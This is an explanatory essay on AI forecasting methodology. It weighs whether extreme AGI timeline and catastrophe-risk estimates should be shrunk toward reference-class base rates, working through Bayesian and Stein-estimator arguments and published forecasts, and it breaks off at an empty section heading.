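# Should extreme AI timeline and risk estimates be shrunk toward reference classes?

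## The estimates in dispute and what shrinking them would mean

AI forecasters disagree by decades about when machines will match skilled people at most cognitive work, a threshold researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also disagree by orders of magnitude about how likely such machines are to cause a catastrophe. Forecasting researchers have long advised that an estimate far from what happened in similar past cases should be moved part of the way back towards them, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. Applying it to AI forecasts is controversial, partly because people disagree about which past cases are similar, and partly because a careful forecaster may have already made the correction.

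Suppose a forecaster who follows the field closely expects AGI in two years. To check this, a reader collects past technologies that seem similar and finds that they took forty years on average to make comparable progress. The reader needs a single estimate to choose a degree or draft a law.

The past technologies in this example form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help estimate its chances. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set or, for questions of timing, how long it usually took. Someone who starts from the base rate takes the outside view. The forecaster who said two years took the inside view by reasoning from the details of the case, such as this year's test results and the money going into computer chips.

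Shrinkage mixes the two. The reader picks a shrinkage weight *w*, between 0 and 1, which is the share that the forecaster's own figure (the raw estimate) keeps:

shrunk estimate = *w* × raw estimate + (1 − *w*) × base rate

With a weight of 0.5 on each, two years and forty years average to 21. With a weight of 0.9 on the two years, the average is just under six. Even "shrink it halfway" does not specify a single number, because the answer also depends on the scale. If the reader averages the logarithms of the two waiting times, so that doubling counts the same at any length, the half-weight answer drops from 21 years to about nine. The same is true of probabilities. If the raw estimate for some disaster is 30% and the base rate is, purely for the arithmetic, 2%, the plain average is 16%. Averaging the log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), gives about 9%, and this scale better suits probabilities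 near 0 or 1.

We can test whether shrinking improves forecasts if we have enough forecasts with known outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Someone who gives the base rate for every case can be well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help distinguish one case from another.

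Neither measure is available yet for AGI itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that even people who know AI systems well have no track record of forecasting it. The evidence therefore has to come from forecasts of other things.

### Where the estimates stand in December 2026

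Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds to a date before 2029. The group reasons entirely from the inside view. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and the group's simple extrapolations from figures of this kind gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

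Two founders of Google DeepMind have also given short timelines for AGI. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected "full AGI" three to six years later. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

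The blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasting platform Metaculus fall in between. Alexander's even-odds date in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is 2034. Metaculus's median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues note that its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than those in many definitions.

The later dates come mostly from surveys. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, regularly questions computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. It asks the same questions of the general public and of superforecasters, people who were accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The panel began with more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)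 gives the results of a question on AGI from the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
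| Shane Legg | December 2025 | AI that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI under the platform's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
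| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the panel will come to agree before 2100, and the experts give a 20% chance that it won't. For an expert who held all the median answers, the overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The experts put the 75% point at 2065, so a straight line between the two dates gives an overall median of 2057 or 2058. This is rough, since there may be no single expert who holds all the median answers, but it puts the experts further from the AI Futures Project than the 2050 figure does.

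Forecasters disagree even more about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, with estimates ranging from near zero to tens of percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated such risks. According to Sarma and colleagues, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of debate.

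### How much of the gap is definition

The third column of the table omits some important distinctions. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related concepts, from performing most economically valuable work to causing a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. They also separate three moments that people conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. In American manufacturing, electricity took two to four decades after its adoption to affect productivity across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

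The number of years that a change of definition adds to a forecast varies by source. The AI Futures Project calls automated AI research "likely in 2027" but gives the automation of all white-collar work roughly even odds by the end of that year. Legg puts three to six years between his two levels. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues review, produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, 69 years later.

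That last gap deserves some suspicion. Sarma and colleagues attribute it in one place to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and in another to how the question was framed. The framing explanation seems at least as good. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so at most part of the 69-year gap can reflect considered beliefs about the future.

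Definitions can also make people appear to agree when they do not. Legg and Hassabis both seem to be saying "about 2028", but the test Hassabis has proposed for AGI is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. The test is whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could derive general relativity by itself. By Legg's spacing, minimal AGI in 2028 would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, but Hassabis's range ends in 2029.

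The most useful comparison is between forecasts with similar targets. LEAP's target is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The AI Futures Project's second target is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This target is, if anything, the more demanding of the two on ability alone, yet Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of reaching it before 2028. The LEAP experts give a 25% chance of reaching their own target by 2039, even assuming that the panel agrees at some point this century. LEAP also requires a price limit, a commercial release and a vote, but those conditions might explain a difference of a few years, hardly one of two decades. Sarma and colleagues reach the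 same view on different grounds, noting that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timelines.

Some of the gap arises because the LEAP panelists answered six months before the AI Futures Project published. AI capabilities changed even while the survey was open. When it began, the longest software tasks that any AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert about 1.5 hours. By 8 May, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert forecast for the end of the year.

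### Asking a panel about the panel

LEAP's definition also depends on a vote, so panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, not the probability that it will exist. Two panelists can therefore give the same answer while disagreeing about AGI. A panelist who is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 but sees a 20% chance that the panel will refuse to recognise it should answer 80%. Another panelist might give AGI a 75% chance, trust the panel to recognise it, and see a 20% chance that the panel would mistake something lesser for AGI if AGI didn't arrive. This panelist should also answer 80%, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. The dates have the same problem, since the panel may take years to agree that AGI exists after a few members first recognise it.

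Critics first raised this about a question in the opening round of 2025, where the wording was worse. Panelists had to forecast what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The institute at first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. That figure is a predicted share of votes, which can't be converted into a probability, and the institute corrected its report. Its researchers defended the general approach, arguing that a vote gives them something definite to score, whereas people may well still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. That is a fair reason to ask about votes, and doing so helps anyone who later wants to know which forecasters were accurate. But it also makes the 80% and the 2050 weaker evidence of what experts believe about AI than they appear to be.

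### Extreme in both directions

People who call AI forecasts extreme usually mean short timelines and high risk figures. But an estimate is extreme only relative to a reference class, and shrinkage moves estimates towards that class from either side. If a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, averaging it equally with the same invented base rate of 2% raises it to about 1%. Averaging in log odds raises it to 0.14%, which is still fourteen times the original figure. The survey median of 2116 for full automation is ninety years away, and half-weight shrinkage towards a forty-year base rate would bring it forward to 2091. The same calculation would push the LEAP experts' 2050 back to 2058.

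An AGI date of 2050 is not extreme under another reference class, past AGI predictions. Sarma and colleagues cite limited data in which forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were asked. For a forecast made in 2026, that range includes 2050. The match could reflect sober judgment or habit.

Anyone who shrinks only the early dates and the high risks therefore needs a separate reason for leaving the other estimates alone, and recent experience does not obviously provide one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026, and that for the most part only the leaders of AI companies expected too much.

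Supporters of shrinking argue that individual estimates are noisy and that those furthest from the base rate are likely to contain the most error, so readers should move them toward the base rate before relying on them. Opponents reply that a competent forecaster has already started from the base rate and moved away from it because of evidence, so shrinking the estimate discards some of that evidence. Others reject the assumption, shared by both sides, that a base rate is available, arguing that nothing in history resembles AGI closely enough to supply one.

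## The case for shrinking: noisy estimates are too far from the average

The argument for shrinking assumes only that AI forecasters make errors, not that they are careless or biased. Suppose many people each estimate a different quantity and guess too high as often as too low. Some of the highest estimates will be high because the true value is high, and others because somebody happened to err upwards on an ordinary case. The highest estimates will therefore be too high on average, and the lowest too low. A reader who moves all the estimates part of the way towards the average will make smaller errors overall.

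### How much of the estimate to keep

How far to move them depends on two variances (a variance is the average squared distance from the mean). *T* is the variance of the true values, which measures how much the cases in the reference class really differ from one another. *E* is the variance of the forecasters' errors. If a reader keeps a share *w* of the raw estimate and takes the rest from the base rate, the result misses the truth by

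*w* × error − (1 − *w*) × (true value − base rate)

The first part is error that the reader has let in. The second is a real difference between this case and the average that the reader has ignored. If the errors have nothing to do with the true values, the average squared miss is *w*²*E* + (1 − *w*)²*T*. It is smallest when *wE* = (1 − *w*)*T*, which gives

*w* = *T* / (*T* + *E*)

Statisticians call this the normal–normal rule. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, no other way of combining the two numbers has a smaller average squared miss. When *T* and *E* are equal, the weight is 0.5 and the average squared miss is half that of either number alone.

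By this formula, the noisiest estimates should move most. If the typical error is half as large as the typical difference between cases, *E* is a quarter of *T* and the estimate keeps 80% of its distance from the base rate. If the typical error is twice as large as that difference, *E* is four times *T* and the estimate keeps only 20%.

The earlier example combined a forecast of AGI in two years with a base rate of forty years, weighting them equally on a logarithmic scale, to get about nine years. Suppose another forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the base rate is 1%. The corresponding odds are 1 to 3 and 1 to 99. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 1 to the square root of 3 × 99, or about 1 to 17, which is a probability of 5.5%. Both base rates are illustrative.

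| Typical error, compared with real differences between cases | Weight on the raw estimate | Two years, shrunk towards forty | 25%, shrunk towards 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.2 | 22 years | 2% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 8.9 years | 5.5% |
| Half as large | 0.8 | 3.6 years | 14% |

The raw forecast, counted from December 2026, is AGI at the end of 2028, and the shrunk forecasts are mid-2030, late 2035 and late 2048. Two readers can agree on the raw estimate, the base rate and whether to shrink, and still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of seven. Most of the practical work is therefore in working out how much weight to give the raw estimate and how much to give the base rate.

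### Asking an expert for the weight

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American defence research agency, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a five-step way to do this by interview. They argued that people make predictions as extreme as the evidence they are based on. For example, an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of novels will probably predict that the book's sales will be in the top 5%. But sales depend on much besides what impresses editors, so the best prediction lies somewhere between the top 5% and the average.

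1. The expert picks a reference class. For a novel, this could be the author's other books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. A broad class supplies more data, while a narrow one resembles the case more closely.
2. The expert estimates how outcomes in that class vary, starting with the average. Say it is 4,000 copies.
3. The expert makes an intuitive prediction for the book at hand, say 12,000 copies.
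4. The expert judges how well such predictions track outcomes, as a correlation between 0 and 1. Past records are the best guide. Without them, the expert can say how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a rough correlation of 0.6.
5. The prediction keeps that share of its distance from the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

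The correlation can serve as the weight here because an expert who matches impressions to outcomes makes predictions exactly as spread out as the outcomes. In the derivation above, each prediction was instead the true value plus an unrelated error, which makes predictions more spread out than outcomes. The right weight is then the square of the correlation, 0.36, and the forecast drops to 6,880. Choosing the weight therefore requires knowing how spread out a forecaster's predictions are, as well as how well they track events.

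Kahneman and Tversky accepted that this procedure will almost never predict a runaway bestseller, which an editor could object to. They argued that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by also predicting many that don't happen, and that this is usually not worthwhile. Someone preparing for a catastrophe may disagree, since a missed disaster can do far more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to act on a small probability, but it doesn't make the probability larger.

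The same reasoning applies to the range around a forecast. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for its reference class, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4 it should be 92% as wide, so a moderately informative signal barely narrows the range. A forecaster whose range for AGI is a tenth as wide as the reference class's implicitly claims a correlation of 0.995. People usually claim too much precision. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, the truth typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than a quarter of the time.

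They acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested the five steps. The best early demonstration of shrinking came from statistics, where researchers calculated the weight from the data themselves.

### Eighteen baseball players

In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a simple formula for estimating several quantities at once. If there are at least three, and the errors are independent and normal with a known variance, shrinking the raw estimates gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving them alone. This holds whatever the true values are, and whatever point the estimates move towards, although a well-chosen point helps much more. With the error variance scaled to 1, each estimate keeps this share of its distance from the chosen point:

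1 − (*k* − 2) / *S*

Here *k* is the number of quantities and *S* is the sum of the squared distances between the raw estimates and the point. If the estimates scatter only slightly more than error alone would cause, *S* is close to *k* and they move most of the way to the point. Wide scatter makes *S* large, and the estimates then hardly move. *T* doesn't have to be known in advance, because it can be estimated from the scatter.

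Statisticians were slow to use the result, partly because they doubted that it would matter in practice. Efron and Morris (*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, 1975) tested it on 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used only those results to predict each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. According to Albert (*Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, 2024), they deliberately started with an extreme performer, Roberto Clemente, who was batting .400, and then looked for others with the same number of at-bats.

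The formula, adjusted slightly because the target was the players' own average, kept only 21% of each player's distance from it. Most of the early differences looked like luck. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used. In plain batting averages, it fell from 0.077 to 0.022, as Albert reports from their later article on the same players. The shrunk estimate was more accurate than the raw one for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson, for example, started at .178. Shrinking raised his forecast to .244, and he went on to hit .316.

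Clemente was one of the three exceptions. The formula cut his estimate from .400 to .290, and he hit .346, so the shrunk estimate was slightly further off than the raw one. Efron and Morris already knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptionally good hitter. They tried a version that limits how far any one estimate can move. It put Clemente at .334 and reduced the total error to about a quarter of the raw total. A stricter limit put him at .351, closer to his actual average, but lost some of the reduction in total error.

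The baseball example shows that shrinking can remove most of the error even when the sample includes a star. But the guarantee covers only the total error across many quantities, so an opponent of shrinking could say that AGI is an exception, as Clemente was. A supporter can reply that everyone with a bold forecast believes theirs is the exception. Clemente's earlier seasons justified treating him differently, and a forecaster who wants to treat AGI differently needs evidence of similar quality.

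### Why the estimates people hear about are worse

So far we have assumed that the reader sees every estimate. In practice people pay attention to some forecasts and never hear of others, which introduces a further error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this error for people choosing between options. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, unbiased error whose standard deviation is 1. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be 0.85 too high, although none of the three was biased before the choice.

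Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

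If the analyst shrinks every estimate by the correct weight before picking the highest, the disappointment disappears on average. AI forecasts are harder to correct because many people estimate the same quantity, and a newcomer may hear only the most striking answer. If a hundred equally skilled forecasters made independent errors, the highest estimate would exceed the truth by about 2.5 times the typical error. The normal–normal rule doesn't correct for that, because it treats the estimate as one drawn at random. The reader would have to shrink further or, better, look up the other 99 estimates. The lowest estimates are too low for the same reason, so a sceptic who becomes famous for putting the risk at one in a million is as suspect as a forecaster who becomes famous for 90%.

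It is hard to say how strongly this applies to AI. Newspapers have more reason to report "AGI by 2028" than "AGI around 2045", but some forecasters attract attention because they were right before, which favours accuracy. AI forecasters also read one another, so they can share errors. Shared errors make the most extreme estimate stand out less from the rest, but averaging the whole group doesn't remove them.

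### From charities to AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known version of this argument among people who worry about AI. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he criticized donors who multiply rough guesses together and take the answer at face value, because this gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics, which is the normal–normal rule.

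Karnofsky illustrated shrinkage with a website that rates beers. The site gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the overall average, 3.66 out of 5, before counting the real ones. A single five-star review therefore lifts a beer only to 3.78, while a hundred of them lift it to 4.88. The earlier formula applies here because averaging more reviews reduces the variance of the error. By the same formula, if one estimate deserves a weight of 0.5, the average of four equally good, independent estimates deserves 0.8.

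He concluded that when a claim's possible error grows with its size, "an ungrounded estimate making an extravagant claim ought to be more or less discarded." Suppose the base rate is 0, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of *X* on such thin evidence that the error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The best estimate is then *X* / (*X*² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Once *X* exceeds 1, a bigger claim should move the reader less.

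In the comments on the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but disputed this result. He argued that the adjustment has to suit the distribution, and that the normal curve is the wrong choice in cases like this one. The normal curve makes very large values almost impossible, so the formula treats nearly all of an extreme claim's distance from the average as error. If the history of technology contains rare but enormous jumps, forecasters should shrink extreme forecasts less than the normal–normal rule requires.

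The philosophy blog post *error adjusted expected value* (2011) soon applied the argument to existential risk. It compares a rough subjective probability that some futuristic technology will destroy the world with a well-established probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth. Even if the two numbers are the same, people should barely change their prior beliefs in response to the first, but should accept the second almost unadjusted.

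Experiments have led forecasting researchers to a similar position. In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) reduce their field's advice to "be conservative" and give 28 guidelines for doing so. Of the 105 papers they found with relevant experimental comparisons, 102 supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline raised forecast error by more than 40% on average. They especially criticize the belief that things are different now, which they blame for disastrous forecasts from the Dutch tulip bubble to the dot-com boom.

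This evidence supports shrinking less directly than the totals suggest. Many of the 28 guidelines concern other things, such as combining several forecasts or breaking a problem into parts. The guideline closest to using a reference class is to compare the case with similar past ones in a structured way. It cut error by 57%, but that figure comes from only three papers. Armstrong and colleagues also say they began with a narrower rule, to "reduce the amount of change that is forecast in the presence of uncertainty", and gave it up. A poor country that has just removed large barriers to trade, for example, may well grow faster than before, and cutting its growth forecast would ignore what economists know. They instead call a forecast conservative if it is "consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past". An AI forecaster with good evidence of faster progress could claim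 to meet that definition.

Another commentary, *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, supports several of the principles but calls for more work on how far they apply to probabilities and ranges, the form of most AI forecasts. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, is more enthusiastic, partly because trends that flatten over time have done well in tests. He recalls a 1989 book in which Steven Schnaars reviewed thirty years of forecasts about new technologies and markets. Schnaars advised readers to "be especially suspicious of forecasts that are based on accelerating trends in growth," because those had produced the largest errors. The AI Futures Project's dates depend on AI progress accelerating in this way.

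Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has argued that people should distrust their own ability to reason through long, model-heavy arguments about AI. One of his examples is an argument for short timelines from some years ago. Its proponents reasoned that AI had reached roughly the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But capable people had seen insect-level intelligence in machines before. Hans Moravec saw it in the AI of the 1980s, Nick Bostrom later dated it to the 1970s, and Rodney Brooks built a research programme in the 1990s on working upwards from insects. An impression that people form so easily, and at such different times, is noisy evidence of how capable AI is. Garfinkel allows that careful tests of the comparison would weaken this objection, and that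 people have sometimes relied too heavily on past cases, as when many underreacted to the first reports of COVID-19.

The formula gives less weight to conclusions that rest on more steps. Suppose each step adds an independent error whose variance, on the logarithmic scale, is a quarter of the variance of the true values. The weight is then 0.8 for a conclusion that rests on one step, 0.5 for four steps, and 0.2 for sixteen.

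### What has to be true for the rule to work

The derivation assumes that nobody has yet adjusted the raw estimate. To check this for an editor who has predicted a book's sales, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking what share of comparable manuscripts would have made a stronger impression, and what share of comparable books sold more than the predicted number. If both answers are 5%, the editor has made no allowance for uncertainty. An analyst could similarly ask an AI forecaster who says two years what share of past technologies looked at least this promising, and what share arrived at least this fast. If the second share is much larger, the forecaster has already moved towards the average, and shrinking the estimate again would count the base rate twice.

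The reader also has to judge the variance of the error, and there is no record of past AGI forecasts from which to calculate it. Under any one definition AGI can arrive only once, so when forecasters give dates decades apart for the same target, at least some of them are making large errors. Their disagreement doesn't show which of them to trust. Karnofsky criticised people who sense that an estimate is too high and multiply it by 10% or 20%, because nothing ties the size of the cut to the weakness of the evidence. The same objection applies to halving every estimate's distance from the average.

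Finally, the base rate has to be relevant. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions have almost no useful reference class. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, which looks a good deal like a question about AGI. They suggested that changing the quantity can help, since the percentages by which two very different inventions exceeded their budgets can be compared even though their costs may not be. Karnofsky was less hopeful about evaluating charities. He could not say whether to compare a charity that treats parasitic worms with similar charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and he preferred an openly stated intuition to a formula that omits most of what he knew. The choice of reference class can matter as much as the weight it is given. For the forecaster who said 25%, the half-weight answer is 5.5% with a base rate of 1%, 1.8%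 with a base rate of 0.1%, and about 12% with a base rate of 5%.

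## The case against shrinking: the base rate is already in the estimate

Shrinking counts the base rate twice if the forecaster has already allowed for it, and opponents of shrinking say that a careful forecaster has.

### Using the prior twice

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. The forecaster starts with prior odds, which may come from a base rate. They multiply these by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not:

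posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An earlier example shrank a 25% risk of an AI catastrophe towards an illustrative base rate of 1%. Suppose the forecaster had started from that base rate and reached 25% by Bayes' rule, using evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33 to turn odds of 1 to 99 into 1 to 3. The base rate is then already in the 25%. If a reader gives the base rate half the weight in log odds, the estimate drops to 5.5%. The forecaster would have reached 5.5% from evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 5.7, the square root of 33, so the reader has discarded much of the evidence without finding fault with any of it.

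Statisticians who study how to combine forecasts accept this argument when the forecaster is calibrated. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, adopt the principle that someone who hears from a single calibrated expert should use that expert's probability unchanged. If the expert is not calibrated, the listener should correct the figure first. Shrinking suits an expert whose past forecasts were too extreme, but if they were too timid, the listener should make the figure more extreme.

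AI forecasters differ in how much they have already adjusted their estimates, and readers can rarely tell how much because published dates seldom come with a list of adjustments. The AI Futures Project reasons from the inside view alone, so its dates may contain no base rate. Superforecasters probably use one. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists fifteen things associated with accuracy in a large series of geopolitical forecasts, with the outside view in twelfth place. Some people move their AGI date later because those who think AI is important tend to expect it soon. Others double their estimate of the time remaining because things usually take longer than expected.

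Suppose the right weight on an unadjusted estimate is 0.5 and the estimate's average squared error is 1. Shrinking it once lowers the error to 0.5. Shrinking it a second time leaves only a quarter of the original distance from the base rate and raises the error to 0.625. Failing to shrink a raw estimate therefore adds 0.5 to the error, while shrinking an adjusted one again adds 0.125. A reader who cannot tell which kind they have can expect a smaller error from shrinking, unless they are at least 80% sure that the forecaster already did. For other weights *w*, the threshold is 1/(1 + *w*²), which never falls below one half.

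This reply to the double-counting argument is good, but it assumes the forecaster and the reader use the same base rate. If the forecaster started from a different reference class, a reader who shrinks the estimate is replacing the forecaster's class with their own, and needs a reason to think their own is better.

### Evidence that outweighs a base rate

A likelihood ratio of 100 turns a prior of 1% into a posterior of about 50%, and simple observations can supply evidence that strong. A coin drawn at random from a bag of 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin has a 1% chance of being two-headed. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so seven heads in a row have a likelihood ratio of 128 and raise that chance to 56%. The 56% already accounts for how rare two-headed coins are, so averaging it with the 1% would count that rarity twice. Opponents of shrinking think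 that direct evidence about AI, such as its measured abilities and the growth in computing power, can outweigh a base rate for new technologies in the same way.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objects to people who treat the base rate as the end of the discussion, but he accepts that relying on it works for homework. In one experiment he describes, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar tasks in the past, they also said one day before the deadline. In another, people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and those who had not expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Thinking about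 the details had only made people more optimistic, so a forecaster who used the past average alone would have done better.

We know that predicting from similar past cases works for homework and shopping because researchers have many such cases, which resemble the next case about as closely as they resemble one another. Yudkowsky complained that people applied the same advice to AI, where no comparable experiments exist. One commentator had dismissed self-improving AI as another belief in the coming of a new world, a class with an alleged success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson had extrapolated from four past jumps in growth, including farming and industry, to an economy that would double every week or two. Hanson warned that people who argued for an exception were often showing off their knowledge. In Bayesian terms, someone who stops at the base rate assigns a likelihood ratio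 of 1 to every argument they have not yet heard.

Hanson replied under Yudkowsky's post that he had engaged with arguments about AI at length and had never tried to end the conversation. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. Outside views use surface features that have proved useful before, while inside views need longer chains of inference and more abstract concepts. He wanted Yudkowsky to show how well people had done when they reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This position is more defensible than the one Yudkowsky attacked, because someone who holds it can consider every argument while expecting the abstract ones to have likelihood ratios close to 1.

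Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, thought the term "outside view" had become a problem. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he listed the things he had heard people call the outside view, which included using reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods by feel, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He put one well-known model of AI timelines on both this list and a similar list for the inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and argued that people were giving the other methods credit that reference classes had earned. A reviewer of the post answered that the broad distinction between inside and outside views had often helped them make better predictions, and that people could keep the terms if they said which method they meant.

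Kokotajlo would welcome a good reference class for AGI, but his point limits what a reader may shrink towards. The evidence for shrinking comes from cases like the baseball players, where a statistician could calculate the average and the spread, so it doesn't support halving a forecast because its conclusion is strange.

One participant in a recent online debate about superforecasters went further, arguing that low rates of extinction from past technologies lose their relevance once there are strong arguments that superintelligent AI would be abnormal. When another participant called this circular, the first explained that they had not meant to abandon base rates. They thought AI resembled the arrival of a new intelligent species more than a normal technology, and that most of the disagreement was about which of those classes to use. That claim is weaker than saying that arguments can outweigh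 any base rate, and easier to defend.

Supporters of shrinking reply that even when the evidence seems strong, the forecaster may be wrong about how strong it is. Suppose an argument would justify a likelihood ratio of 100 if it were sound and 1 if it were flawed. A reader who starts at 1% should move to about 50% if the argument is sound and stay at 1% if it is flawed. If the reader gives it an even chance of being sound, the estimate should be halfway between, at about 26%. If the chance is only one in ten, the estimate should be about 6%.

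A persuasive argument is also limited as evidence. If clever people could make an equally persuasive case for one in five of the disasters that never happen, hearing such a case has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, which can raise a probability of 1% to at most 4.8%. To justify a ratio of 100, arguments this convincing must turn up for no more than one in a hundred of the false alarms. People in several different decades found the claim that AI had reached insect-level intelligence convincing, which suggests that this standard is hard to meet. According to a comment on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, some machine-learning researchers similarly doubt that abstract theory can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data.

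This reply doesn't justify shrinking every AI forecast by the same proportion. Clever reasoning can make a long argument about what a superintelligent system would want seem right when it's wrong, but it can't as easily distort measurements of what AI systems can do. Forecasts of when a capability will arrive can rely more on such measurements, so they should usually be shrunk less than forecasts of catastrophe.

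### Forecasts that keep moving one way

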